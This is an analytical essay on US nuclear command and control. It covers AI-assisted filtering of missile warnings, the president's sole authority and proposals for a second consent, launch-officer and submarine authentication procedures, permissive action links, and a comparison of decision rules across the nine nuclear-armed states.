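Computers have always done part of this work. Nuclear forces have used automated systems with fixed rules for decades, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out. These systems are reliable in predictable settings but often perform badly in new ones. Current American projects add software that learns from data, either to discard false detections or to combine many sources into one assessment.

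The best-documented project is software that filters out false alarms from the infrared satellites. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false tracks and none of the real ones. In daily use, the same reduction would leave operators with about 1,300 tracks a month.

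The trial result is encouraging but does not rule out a serious error rate. Sodders gives no breakdown of the tracks. If they had the same mix as daily traffic, only about 83 were real, and a filter that misses 3.5 per cent of real launches would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all of them. The published ratio is also rough, since it implies about five real events a month, while Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at one satellite ground station.

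The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations in early 2025. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes its benefits conditionally, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it is in use. A manager at Northrop Grumman, which developed the filter, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks and that the filter would help the human in the loop.

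The filter may well improve the human check by leaving operators fewer tracks to examine. But it isn't an independent second check, because it works on the same satellite data before they do. An operator can still reject a false track that the filter lets through, but may never look at a real one that it discards. Radar would then have to detect the missile, several minutes later.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the software should produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data. The alerts may go to an analyst who must act, to a person who only supervises, or into an automated process. The request covers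 space and missile threats in general and doesn't mention the president's nuclear decision. But Strategic Command wants AI in nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues report that its commander in 2025, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernisation, while insisting that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

Merging data from several sensors can reveal a pattern that no single sensor shows, but it can also hide a disagreement between them. Suppose a satellite reports a launch and a radar that should confirm it detects nothing. An officer who sees both feeds knows that they conflict, but one who sees only a combined score of 70 per cent may not. In June 1980 officers caught the error because they had separate feeds and their screens disagreed. If one program had sent the same mistaken score to all four command posts, their agreement would have been weak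 evidence of an attack, and automation bias might have kept officers from checking further.

The Jamestown Foundation raises the same worry about China. It finds Chinese interest in merging data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It argues that both could undermine dual phenomenology.

Agahi suggests software that looks for unusual sensor readings and warns operators that the equipment may be faulty. This could add a real check because it would examine the equipment instead of interpreting the same supposed missile again. A similar check on outgoing messages might have exposed the 1980 fault at once. The software would help most if it ran separately from the program that produced the alert and operators kept the original feeds.

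No such program can learn from records of a real nuclear attack between major powers, because there are none. Messmer warns that a system trained on data from other crises may miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Engineers can test the program on thousands of false tracks and ordinary launches, but they have only simulations of an attack, like the one that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

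## Ordering nuclear use: where one person decides

Many sensors and officers may contribute to a warning of attack, but one person decides how to respond. An American president can order a nuclear strike even if every adviser objects. This power, known as sole authority, rests mostly on policy and tradition, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). Its usual legal justification is the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

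The president's sole authority began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President". President Truman had played little part in the orders for the first two bombs. In 1948 the weapons still had no locks, so anyone who held one could have set it off. When defence officials wanted the armed forces to take custody of them that year, Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. The National Security Council wrote the president's authority into policy that September.

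Defenders of sole authority now argue mainly that one person can decide quickly. In the 1950s, though, the need for speed led President Eisenhower to share the power, and for much of the Cold War a general could also decide alone to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Eisenhower doubted that his orders could reach the forces in time, so he authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, at first for air defence and later in reply to a major attack if they could not consult him. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson narrowed them after all the advisers at a meeting in October 1968 urged him to. The last formal grant of advance authority that Knight-Boyle identifies, which let NORAD's commander use low-yield weapons to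 defend American or Canadian territory, ended in 1992.

### What the president does and what officers check

Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that it matters whether the military wakes the president or the president wakes the military. The procedure is much the same in both cases, but the president is short of time only when the military wakes him.

An officer at the Pentagon's command centre opens a "decision conference" with the president and his advisers. A military aide, usually a major or the naval equivalent, is always near the president with a briefcase known as the football, which contains communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of these options, ask for a new one or do nothing. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons.

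To give an order, the president identifies himself with a code from a card called the biscuit. The command centre then turns the order into an emergency action message, which it could send within about a minute. The code only shows that the speaker is the president. It doesn't unlock any weapon, although people often say that he carries "the nuclear codes". Knight-Boyle repeats reports that Bill Clinton lost his card for months, and that Ronald Reagan's ended up in a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981. Such losses mainly threaten the "always" side of the dilemma, because a president without his card may struggle to prove who he is.

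The advisers' role is to inform the president. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in a September 2021 memorandum that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that the chairman would join the decision conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed".

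The defence secretary has less power over nuclear use than his title suggests. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service wrote that he might confirm that an order came from the president, but that an officer in the command centre could do this instead. Under that description, the secretary would not have to agree with the president's decision. The current edition of the briefing leaves out the point about confirmation.

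Officers authenticate a nuclear order but don't judge whether it is wise, for two reasons. The first is practical. An officer can check in seconds whether a code matches, but to judge the decision he would need intelligence about the enemy, knowledge of any diplomacy under way and a view of what the country should risk. The second is civilian control. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) states that nuclear use "will always be a political decision and not a military one". An officer who blocked an order because he thought it unwise would take that decision away from an elected civilian. Even Senator Ed Markey, who wants to limit the president's power, has said that the country should not rely on generals to check the president.

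The decision therefore has no second role for a human or machine to fill. A program could help confirm the president's identity, but he would still make the decision alone.

### Refusing an illegal order

American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. An officer who mistakes a lawful order for an unlawful one and disobeys it can face up to five years' confinement in peacetime, or death in wartime.

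Under the law of armed conflict, a nuclear strike must be militarily necessary, it must distinguish military targets from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be out of proportion to the military aim. Lawyers review the prepared options before they go into the president's book, and they review new ones more quickly in a crisis. This is a real check, but lawyers review the prepared options before anyone knows the circumstances. A strike on missile silos that they approved as a reply to an attack may be unlawful if nobody has attacked.

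Only a few people would know enough to make an informed refusal. Launch crews know almost nothing about why an order has come, and they presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. That leaves the senior officers at the command centre and the commander of Strategic Command. General Robert Kehler, who once held that command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have asked the president for more information before saying no. He thought it implausible, though possible in theory, that officers would simply carry out an illegal order.

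The Congressional Research Service also expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. No officer is publicly known to have refused a president's nuclear order on legal grounds, so these are predictions. They are informed, but the people making them also helped to run the system.

The duty to refuse probably works best when there is no crisis. If a president demanded a strike then, officers would have time to ask questions, and many people would have to cooperate before anything could happen. The duty is a much weaker safeguard during an attack, when the president has only minutes to decide and the officers have even less time to consider his order. A false alarm wouldn't give them clear grounds to refuse either, because they would see the same bad data as the president.

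War falls between these cases, and some insiders worry about it more than about a sudden fit of madness. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official who worked on nuclear plans, said that the system offers little protection against a president who is "erratic in a war". As an example of how far the law might stretch, he said that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, provided that someone could show lawyers it would do so. Officers in a war might well have time to object, but they would find it harder to show that the order was illegal.

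### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training as a missile launch officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of officers later recommended his discharge. Newspapers reported the board's finding at the time, but the exact wording of his question and his reasons for asking it come largely from his later accounts.

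Launch officers could not answer Hering's question by authenticating the order. By most accounts, the Air Force held that they didn't need to know the answer. This position has some merit, because an officer in an underground control centre cannot assess a president's mind, and a force in which every crew tried to do so would be unreliable. But the Air Force could not point to anyone higher up whose agreement the president needed.

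The best-known attempt to provide such a person came a year later. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal was forcing Richard Nixon from office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told officers to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a nuclear order. Knight-Boyle's source for this is Schlesinger's 2014 obituary in The New York Times. No written instruction seems to have surfaced, so the story depends on people's memories. Officers had no obligation to follow such an instruction. An officer who received a properly authenticated order would have had to choose between obeying the president and obeying Schlesinger.

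Milley's case is better documented, though people still disagree about what it meant. After a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, he spoke to his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. He also met officers to review the procedures for a nuclear launch. In Knight-Boyle's account, he advised those involved in nuclear command to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. His memorandum and his testimony to Congress that September record much of this.

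Press coverage often presented the meeting as Milley's attempt to place himself between the president and the weapons. Milley maintained that he had only reviewed existing procedures, which do include the chairman in the decision conference. If he asked only to be called, he was asking officers to follow those procedures. But if they understood that they had to wait for his approval, he was claiming a veto that, according to his own memorandum, he did not have. The public record does not settle what each officer in the room understood.

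A newer story has much weaker support. In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. Newsweek found no corroborating evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*

### Proposals for a second consent

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, scholars of national security, argued in 2017 that a safeguard should not depend on officers disobeying the president without clear legal backing. They proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that a president's nuclear order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Either official could appoint someone to act in their place. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack".

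Their plan would add two civilians with the authority to stop an order, but neither would have to agree that the strike was a good idea. The certificates cover the order's source and legality, so a lawful but foolish order should pass. Knight-Boyle objects that the plan would in practice give unelected officials a veto over the president, and that people might argue about whether an enemy attack was under way. She also doubts that the president's own appointees would stand up to him.

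In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters introduced a simpler version in the U.S. Congress, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. It would bar spending on a first nuclear strike unless the defence secretary had certified to congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The secretary could do this at any time in the seven days before the strike, so it need not cause a long delay. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, written after American attacks on Iran, Peters (2026) argues that the bill would prevent a reckless first strike without weakening the country's defence.

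The bill makes three exceptions:

- a war that Congress has declared;
- a reply to a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally;
- a "launch-on-warning scenario", in which American systems have detected a missile on course for American or allied territory.

The exception for launch on warning matters most for false alarms. The bill doesn't require anyone to confirm the missile with a second kind of sensor or to establish that it carries a nuclear warhead. If a satellite registered sunlight as a launch, officials would probably think the exception applied and go ahead without the certificate. Peters's bill would therefore guard against a president who starts a nuclear war on his own initiative, but would do very little to stop one responding to a false alarm. The exception for declared wars has less effect than it seems to, because the United States has not formally declared war since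 1942.

A president could also dismiss a defence secretary who refused to sign and look for a replacement who would. But a dismissal would take time and alert other people. The secretary might do more good by delaying a bad order and making it known than by formally blocking it.

Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want the second consent to come from Congress. Their bill, reintroduced in January 2025, would bar spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. According to the findings in the Senate version, *S. 192* (2025), a first strike is a major act of war and therefore a matter for Congress under the Constitution.

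In *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, the journalist David Sirota quotes the bill's main clauses and suggests that they would also help military leaders to refuse an order. This is one of the better arguments for the bill. An officer deciding whether to refuse now has to weigh necessity and proportionality, perhaps within minutes. Under the bill, he could check whether Congress had voted, which would be nearly as easy as checking a code.

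The bill counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Missiles still in the air may not meet that test, in which case the bill would forbid a launch under attack unless Congress had already authorised one. The definition would also require two particular people to confirm a real attack, which might have killed one of them. A court or an attorney general might read the words more generously, but officers would need to know the correct reading in advance.

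Knight-Boyle also objects that presidents have often used force without asking Congress, and that limiting a commander-in-chief's choice of weapons in the middle of a war could raise serious constitutional problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* describes whether Congress may limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons at all as an "unresolved question". Jeremy Stone, then the federation's president, argued in 1984, however, that a president who ordered first use alone would be acting unlawfully.

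Neither bill has moved far. Congress Docket's tracking page, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the House version of Markey and Lieu's bill after its referral to committees in January 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025) shows Peters's bill still in committee. Other bills from 2025 would declare a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which would limit the president's choices without requiring anyone else's consent. *H.R. 8902* (2022), a bill from an earlier Congress listed by the Congressional Research Service, would have required the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order.

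The war with Iran has made supporters of such limits more insistent. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president has many of the psychological traits that may lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. Before the war, 61 per cent of Americans were already somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority, according to a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2023.

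### The case for leaving the decision to one person

Speed is the most familiar argument for sole authority, and it is hard to rebut when the country is under attack. If a second official had to agree but was dead, out of reach or opposed, the United States might be unable to respond. Even those who want to involve Congress generally accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult it. But speed is a weak reason to let one person order a first strike when nobody has attacked, and most of the proposals address that case.

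Deterrence is a stronger argument against limits on first use. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force values this vagueness because an enemy can't rule out a nuclear response. Under both bills such a response would count as first use, and an enemy might reasonably doubt that Congress would vote for it. How much this would weaken deterrence is a matter of judgement, since nobody can count the attacks that vagueness has prevented.

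The principle of civilian control is an argument against giving generals a veto, but not against giving one to the defence secretary, the attorney general or Congress, who are all civilians. A narrower objection to giving the two officials a veto is that voters elected the president and not them. That objection doesn't apply to Markey and Lieu's bill, because voters elect Congress too.

Some proposals keep sole authority but are meant to give the president more time. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert and end the option to launch on warning. Weaver replies that the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that two rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Feaver suggests better missile defences, so that a president could wait while interceptors dealt with the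 attack. Knight-Boyle answers that rivals could build more missiles.

She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. That seems too pessimistic about the smaller reforms. Requiring a certificate only for an unprovoked first strike would not affect retaliation, and it would make an impulsive order slower and more visible. It would not stop a determined president with a compliant cabinet, and it would do nothing about false warnings, which are probably the more likely cause of a mistaken launch.

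### Whether other states require a second person's consent

The United States once agreed that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons would also need an ally's consent. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. That promise lapsed after the war. Later agreements committed the United States only to consult, with escape clauses such as "if time permits", the wording that NATO adopted in 1962.

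The table below compares what is publicly known about the nine nuclear-armed states. "High" confidence means a published law, doctrine or official statement supports the entry. The other ratings mean the entry relies on outside accounts, which governments have seldom confirmed and which may be out of date.

| State | Must more than one person consent? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No. The president decides alone. | High |
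| Russia | Not formally. Published doctrine leaves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have their own command briefcases, and it is unclear whether an order needs their participation. | High on the doctrine, low on practice |
| United Kingdom | No. Only the prime minister can authorise use, although military officers must pass on the order. | High on who authorises, moderate on what would follow if a senior officer objected |
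| France | No. The president gives the order, and the chief of the defence staff has it carried out. | High |
| China | Probably. Outside accounts describe a decision by the Communist Party's top leaders and its Central Military Commission. Whether the commission's chairman could act alone is not public. | Low |
| India | On paper, a political council under the prime minister authorises use. Its voting rules are not public. | High on the council, low on whether the prime minister could act alone |
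| Pakistan | On paper, yes. A National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs decides, with the prime minister in the chair. Many analysts think that the army has the greatest influence. | Moderate on the formal rule, low on practice |
| Israel | Unknown. The government does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Some accounts suggest that the prime minister needs the defence minister's agreement. | Very low |
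| North Korea | No. A law of 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command. | High on the law, low on practice |

The Nautilus Institute's finding that authority nearly always rests with one leader fits the United States, Britain, France and North Korea well. It fits India and Pakistan less well, at least formally, because each assigns the decision to a council. But a council doesn't guarantee a second consent. Its meeting may add little if the members owe their jobs to the chair or if the army has already decided.

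India and China have both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and neither has traditionally planned to fire within minutes of a warning. Leaders who expect to absorb an attack and retaliate later have time to consult one another. This may help explain why shared decisions seem more acceptable in those countries than in the United States or Russia. Pakistan fits this explanation poorly, because it keeps the option of first use but still formally gives the decision to a council.

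North Korea's law also requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's leadership or its nuclear command. This resembles the American standing orders that Johnson narrowed in 1968. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for a similar purpose. Such arrangements preserve the "always" requirement when the one person with authority is dead, but they allow nuclear use without a new decision by anyone at the top.

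## Passing on and carrying out the order: missiles, submarines and aircraft

The emergency action message that carries the president's order to the forces is only about 150 characters long, Knight-Boyle reports. It contains the strike plan, the time of launch, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.

The message is short partly because there may be no time for a second one. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, explains in an article for the Naval Submarine League that a president facing a disabling attack might be able to approve only one message, which would have to set off every part of the American response without ambiguity. It would travel over a network of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's centre, officers aboard an aircraft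 could send the message instead.

### What the crews check

Crews keep sealed code cards in locked safes. When a message arrives, they open the safe and compare the card's codes with those in the message. On a submarine the codes must match "bit for bit", Lyman writes, and the card stays under two-person control until the comparison.

A missile officer at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota describes the same check in Euronews' *In case of nuclear war, Air Force has 247 women at the ready* (2018). If the values don't match, she says, the crew takes no action. Each officer knows only half of the sequence, so neither can complete the check alone.

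She also says that a match means the order comes from the president. That is a fair summary, but the crews rely on the command centre to have identified the president correctly. If officers there were mistaken about who was speaking, the crews would find nothing wrong with the message.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that requires the military services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to release a weapon within the time limit. The time limit covers every step from transmission through decoding, authentication and unlocking to release. Where feasible, flight tests begin with an exercise message, so that they test the crews as well as the missile.

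The results are classified. As Hayes describes the measure, it covers only valid orders, so a high score would show that crews rarely fail to carry out a real order, but not how readily they would accept a false one. The services also leave the measure out when they calculate whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes argues that this omission may make commanders too confident that a strike would go as planned.

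Good results in peacetime don't fully answer him. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, but that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well, since engineers had built it 50 years earlier. The Department of Defense also says that nobody has ever ordered a missile officer to launch a nuclear-armed Minuteman III, the current land-based missile, at an adversary.

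### Land-based missiles

The Air Force keeps up to 400 Minuteman missiles on alert in squadrons of 50. Each squadron has five underground launch control centres, and two officers staff each centre. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean. After authenticating an order, the officers enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their real targets, and then unlock the missiles with the codes in the order.

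Wiese's article from the missile wing in Wyoming, *The myth of the big red button*, quotes an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol. The missile is now ready to fire. To fire it, both officers turn their launch controls together at the time given in the message, which sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a crew would have done this at Delta One, a launch centre in South Dakota that is now a historic site. The officers would have taken two keys from a small red safe above the deputy's console and strapped themselves into their chairs. The commander would have read out the code letter by letter, and the deputy would have checked and repeated each letter. Then they would have turned their keys. The crew would have finished in less than five minutes.

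The controls are too far apart for one officer to operate alone, although he could threaten his colleague. At Delta One the two switches were 12 feet apart, and the officers had to turn them in unison. Wiese describes the present arrangement as a key and three other switches that the crew must turn simultaneously, apparently one for each of their four hands.

Two officers who conspired could cast their centre's vote, but the missiles need votes from two separate crews to launch. The second vote can also come from an airborne command post. A rogue crew would therefore need help from people elsewhere, who could notice for themselves that no order had come. It would also need the unlocking code, which its members don't hold.

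The same voting system keeps a few people from blocking a valid order. Two votes out of five are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the six officers in the other three centres refused. A centre can also send a signal to inhibit the launch, which lets its crew object if it sees another centre attempting something unauthorised. Several centres acting together can override that signal, which Wiese presents as a safeguard against a centre that tries to obstruct an authorised launch.

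If all the crews in a missile field were dead or unwilling, officers aboard an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. Strategic Command grades the radio link between the aircraft and the missile sites every year. Hayes reports that a connection rate of 99 per cent counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

A single officer's refusal therefore matters much less than it did with the Titan II, where each missile had its own crew. A Minuteman officer who refuses withholds only his centre's vote. Launching a squadron's missiles from the ground takes two votes, which means two officers in each of two centres. To prevent that, at least one officer in each of four centres would have to refuse, and even then the aircraft could make up the difference.

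This balance seems reasonable if the main worry is a lone fanatic or objector. It offers much less protection against a mistake that reaches every crew. All five receive the same message and check it against codes from the same authorities, so a false order that convinced one crew would probably convince the others. The second vote is therefore only weak evidence that the order is right, though it is independent evidence that the first crew has not gone rogue.

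The two officers are also not always awake together, because shifts last 24 hours and the rules allow one officer at a time to nap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny*, both must be awake whenever the centre's blast door is open. Crews broke this rule at two bases in 2013, and the Air Force punished the officers. An officer can't launch while the other sleeps, since a launch takes two people. But a sleeping officer can't see what his colleague is doing with the equipment, so for part of most shifts the second person is there only to give consent.

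### Submarines

A missile submarine hides alone at sea, so it can't depend on a second launch centre. The Navy relies instead on having many people aboard take part in a launch.

Lyman describes the procedure that applied until October 1997. The captain and his team checked that the message had exactly the right format, that every part decoded properly and that the sealed codes matched. They also asked whether the message "made sense in the context in which received". The captain then announced over the main loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed, and the executive officer, his second-in-command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew could prepare the missiles only after hearing both announcements.

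The question about context has no equivalent in published accounts of missile crews, and Lyman does not explain how a captain was supposed to answer it. The captain may only have had to check that an order fitted the submarine's alert status and the news it had received, but that left more room for judgement than matching a code does.

The two announcements give the executive officer a veto. If he doubts the order, he can prevent the launch by keeping silent. A launch also depends on other people. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania in which the weapons officer, a lieutenant, held the trigger. Knight-Boyle cites reports that a launch requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

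For years the Navy argued that coded locks would add nothing, because a launch was so complicated and needed so many people. This is partly convincing, since a captain who had lost his mind would need many others to go along with him. But most of those people never see the message. They hear two senior officers say that the order is real, and they have trained to act on that. A larger crew therefore means more people who could refuse, but not more independent checks on the order.

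The Navy's position changed after the Cold War. In 1992 a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. It recommended locking an essential part of each submarine's launch system in a safe that the crew could not open without information from outside. The defence secretary ordered the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive.

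The engineers chose the captain's key, which had been kept with the sealed codes in a safe that two members of the crew could open. They moved it to a new safe, and the crew can work out the combination only from a value in the emergency action message. Ashore, the team that sets the combination splits into two groups, and each group knows only half. Every American missile submarine had the new safe by 1 October 1997.

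The designers had to protect the ability to launch when ordered as carefully as they guarded against an unauthorized launch, so the new step could not delay a launch, lengthen the message or make the missiles less reliable. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so the second is a spare in case the first jams. The double locks on a storage vault, by contrast, require two people.

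Sources disagree somewhat about why the Navy did this. Knight-Boyle treats the change as the end of the crews' technical ability to launch without contact with their commanders. Lyman insists that it was not aimed at rogue crews, and says that the commission examined that danger and judged the argument for it "fallacious". In his account, the benefit is that the captain gets two independent assurances. Separate organisations create the authentication codes and the safe's combination and send them by separate paths, so a forger would have to obtain both.

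The two accounts are compatible, since one describes the purpose and the other the effect. A crew that can't get the captain's key can't launch, whatever the commission thought of rogue crews. Lyman later managed weapon safety programmes, and his article was in part a rebuttal of *Crimson Tide*, a film about a mutiny over a launch order, so he had reason to defend the submarine force's reputation. But his point about the forger is a good one, because the new safe adds a second check on the message itself, which a large crew never provided.

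### The submarine B-59

The best-known refusal by an officer at sea took place on a Soviet submarine that apparently had no such lock. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine, B-59, to the surface. The American crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had been out of contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down and the heat on board was severe.

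Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to make the nuclear torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after speaking to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, who happened to be travelling on board.

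In the popular version, all three had to agree before the torpedo could be fired, and only Arkhipov voted against it. In the same version, the other submarines in the group needed only the captain and the political officer to agree. If that is right, the requirement for a third consent, which existed only by chance, prevented a nuclear attack on the American fleet.

There is little evidence of a vote. Orlov described a conversation, not a formal veto. Other veterans of the voyage have questioned whether Savitsky gave the order at all, and accounts differ on whether he could have used the torpedo without permission from Moscow. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby, and he thought a captain blinded by their lights might have dived and concluded that he was at war.

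Arkhipov, a senior colleague, probably helped Savitsky, the frightened captain, to wait. He had no better information than Savitsky, since both had heard the same explosions and were cut off from Moscow. But he could contribute a different temperament and enough rank to be listened to, neither of which depends on a written rule. B-59 is therefore some evidence for the value of a second person's judgement, but poor evidence that a formal requirement for three consents works.

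### Bombers and single-seat aircraft

Bomber crews have more time than missile crews. They may fly for many hours before reaching a target, and commanders can recall them until the crews release their weapons.

According to the Department of Defense, a bomber's pre-arming circuit requires an authorisation code, which the crew receives in a nuclear order. Even with the code, one crew member can't pre-arm a weapon without a second member's consent.

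A single-seat fighter has no second person aboard to give that second consent. The U.S. Air Force doesn't state an exception for such aircraft in its chapter on the two-person concept, but it bars pilots with only interim certification from flying them with nuclear weapons on board, which implies that fully certified pilots may.

On the ground, the usual pairs guard and load the weapon. At allied bases, when the allied pilot is the only person with authority to vouch for others near the aircraft, an American custodian must also be present at all times until an authorised release of the weapon. Once the aircraft is in the air, the pilot is alone with the bomb, and the remaining safeguards are his own certification and the coded lock on the weapon.

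This is the closest current practice comes to a crew of one person and one machine. The Air Force accepts this arrangement for single-seat aircraft and compensates with stricter rules about who may fly. The lock can stop a pilot who has no code, but it can't prevent one who has received a genuine code from attacking the wrong target.

### The proposal for the B-21

The B-21, the new American stealth bomber, has room for two people. In August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of the command in charge of the Air Force's bombers and missiles, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who operates the sensors and weapons. The B-2, the current stealth bomber, carries two pilots, and the larger B-52 carries two pilots and other officers.

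Bussiere argued that the aircraft needs skills beyond flying, including electronic warfare, managing sensors and replanning a mission in combat. An Air Force general called the recommendation "pre-decisional" in a statement to the defence news site TWZ, and the service had announced no decision by early November 2025.

TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* infers from the plan that the bomber must be highly automated, perhaps with software that acts as a virtual co-pilot. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* (2025) goes further and concludes that the plan is based on the assumption that AI will take over much of a second pilot's work. Both claims are inferences, and the parts of Bussiere's memo that the articles quote do not mention AI.

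The proposal would still leave two people on board, and the two-person rule has never required both to be pilots. A weapon systems officer who is certified and knows the task could give the second consent as well as a co-pilot could, and might be better at noticing a mistake with the weapons. The F-15E, a two-seat fighter that can carry nuclear bombs, already flies with a pilot and a weapon systems officer.

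Fatigue is a more serious concern. In June 2025, B-2 crews flew for about 37 hours to bomb Iranian nuclear sites with conventional weapons. The B-2 has a small bunk where one pilot can sleep while the other flies. On a flight that long with only one pilot, the weapon systems officer or the aircraft itself would have to take over for hours at a time. The Air Force could require both crew members to be awake before anyone touches the nuclear controls, as it does with missile crews for a launch. But two tired people who have divided the work may check each other less well.

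A 2015 Pentagon report lists the ability to fly with or without a crew as a requirement for the B-21 bomber, although officials say uncrewed missions would come later. Neither TWZ nor Defense-Aerospace reports any plan to fly an uncrewed B-21 with nuclear weapons. Such a flight would remove both people from the cockpit, so someone elsewhere would have to give any consent the rules still required.

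### Locks that no crew can waive

Missiles, submarines and aircraft all now depend on a code from outside, an idea that goes back to the weapons in Europe that worried Congress in 1961. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons spread among NATO forces. Until then, allied troops who overpowered the American custodians might have been able to use the weapons. The locks made the weapons less useful to anyone who held them without the code.

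U.S. Air Force doctrine lists permissive action links and the two-person concept as examples of measures that prevent unauthorised use. A permissive action link is a coded lock, and its advantage is that it works even if the whole crew agrees to launch. A crew that had lost contact, assumed the worst and sincerely believed it should launch still could not arm the weapon without the code.

The locks also stop a loyal crew with a valid reason to use the weapons. If an attack killed everyone who could send the code, the weapons would stay locked. This is one reason the Navy resisted the locks for so long, and why the United States has invested so heavily in airborne command posts and other ways to get a message through.

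A permissive action link is a lock that is part of the weapon or attached to it, and most modern ones accept several codes. The submarine safe protects part of the launch system but leaves the individual missiles unlocked, so Lyman refuses to call it a permissive action link. The difference hardly matters to a crew at sea, because either way they need something that only their commanders can send.

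In all these systems, the machine verifies the code but not the reason for sending it. A person checking the same code might wonder why it had come when there was no sign of a crisis, though the procedures do little to encourage this.

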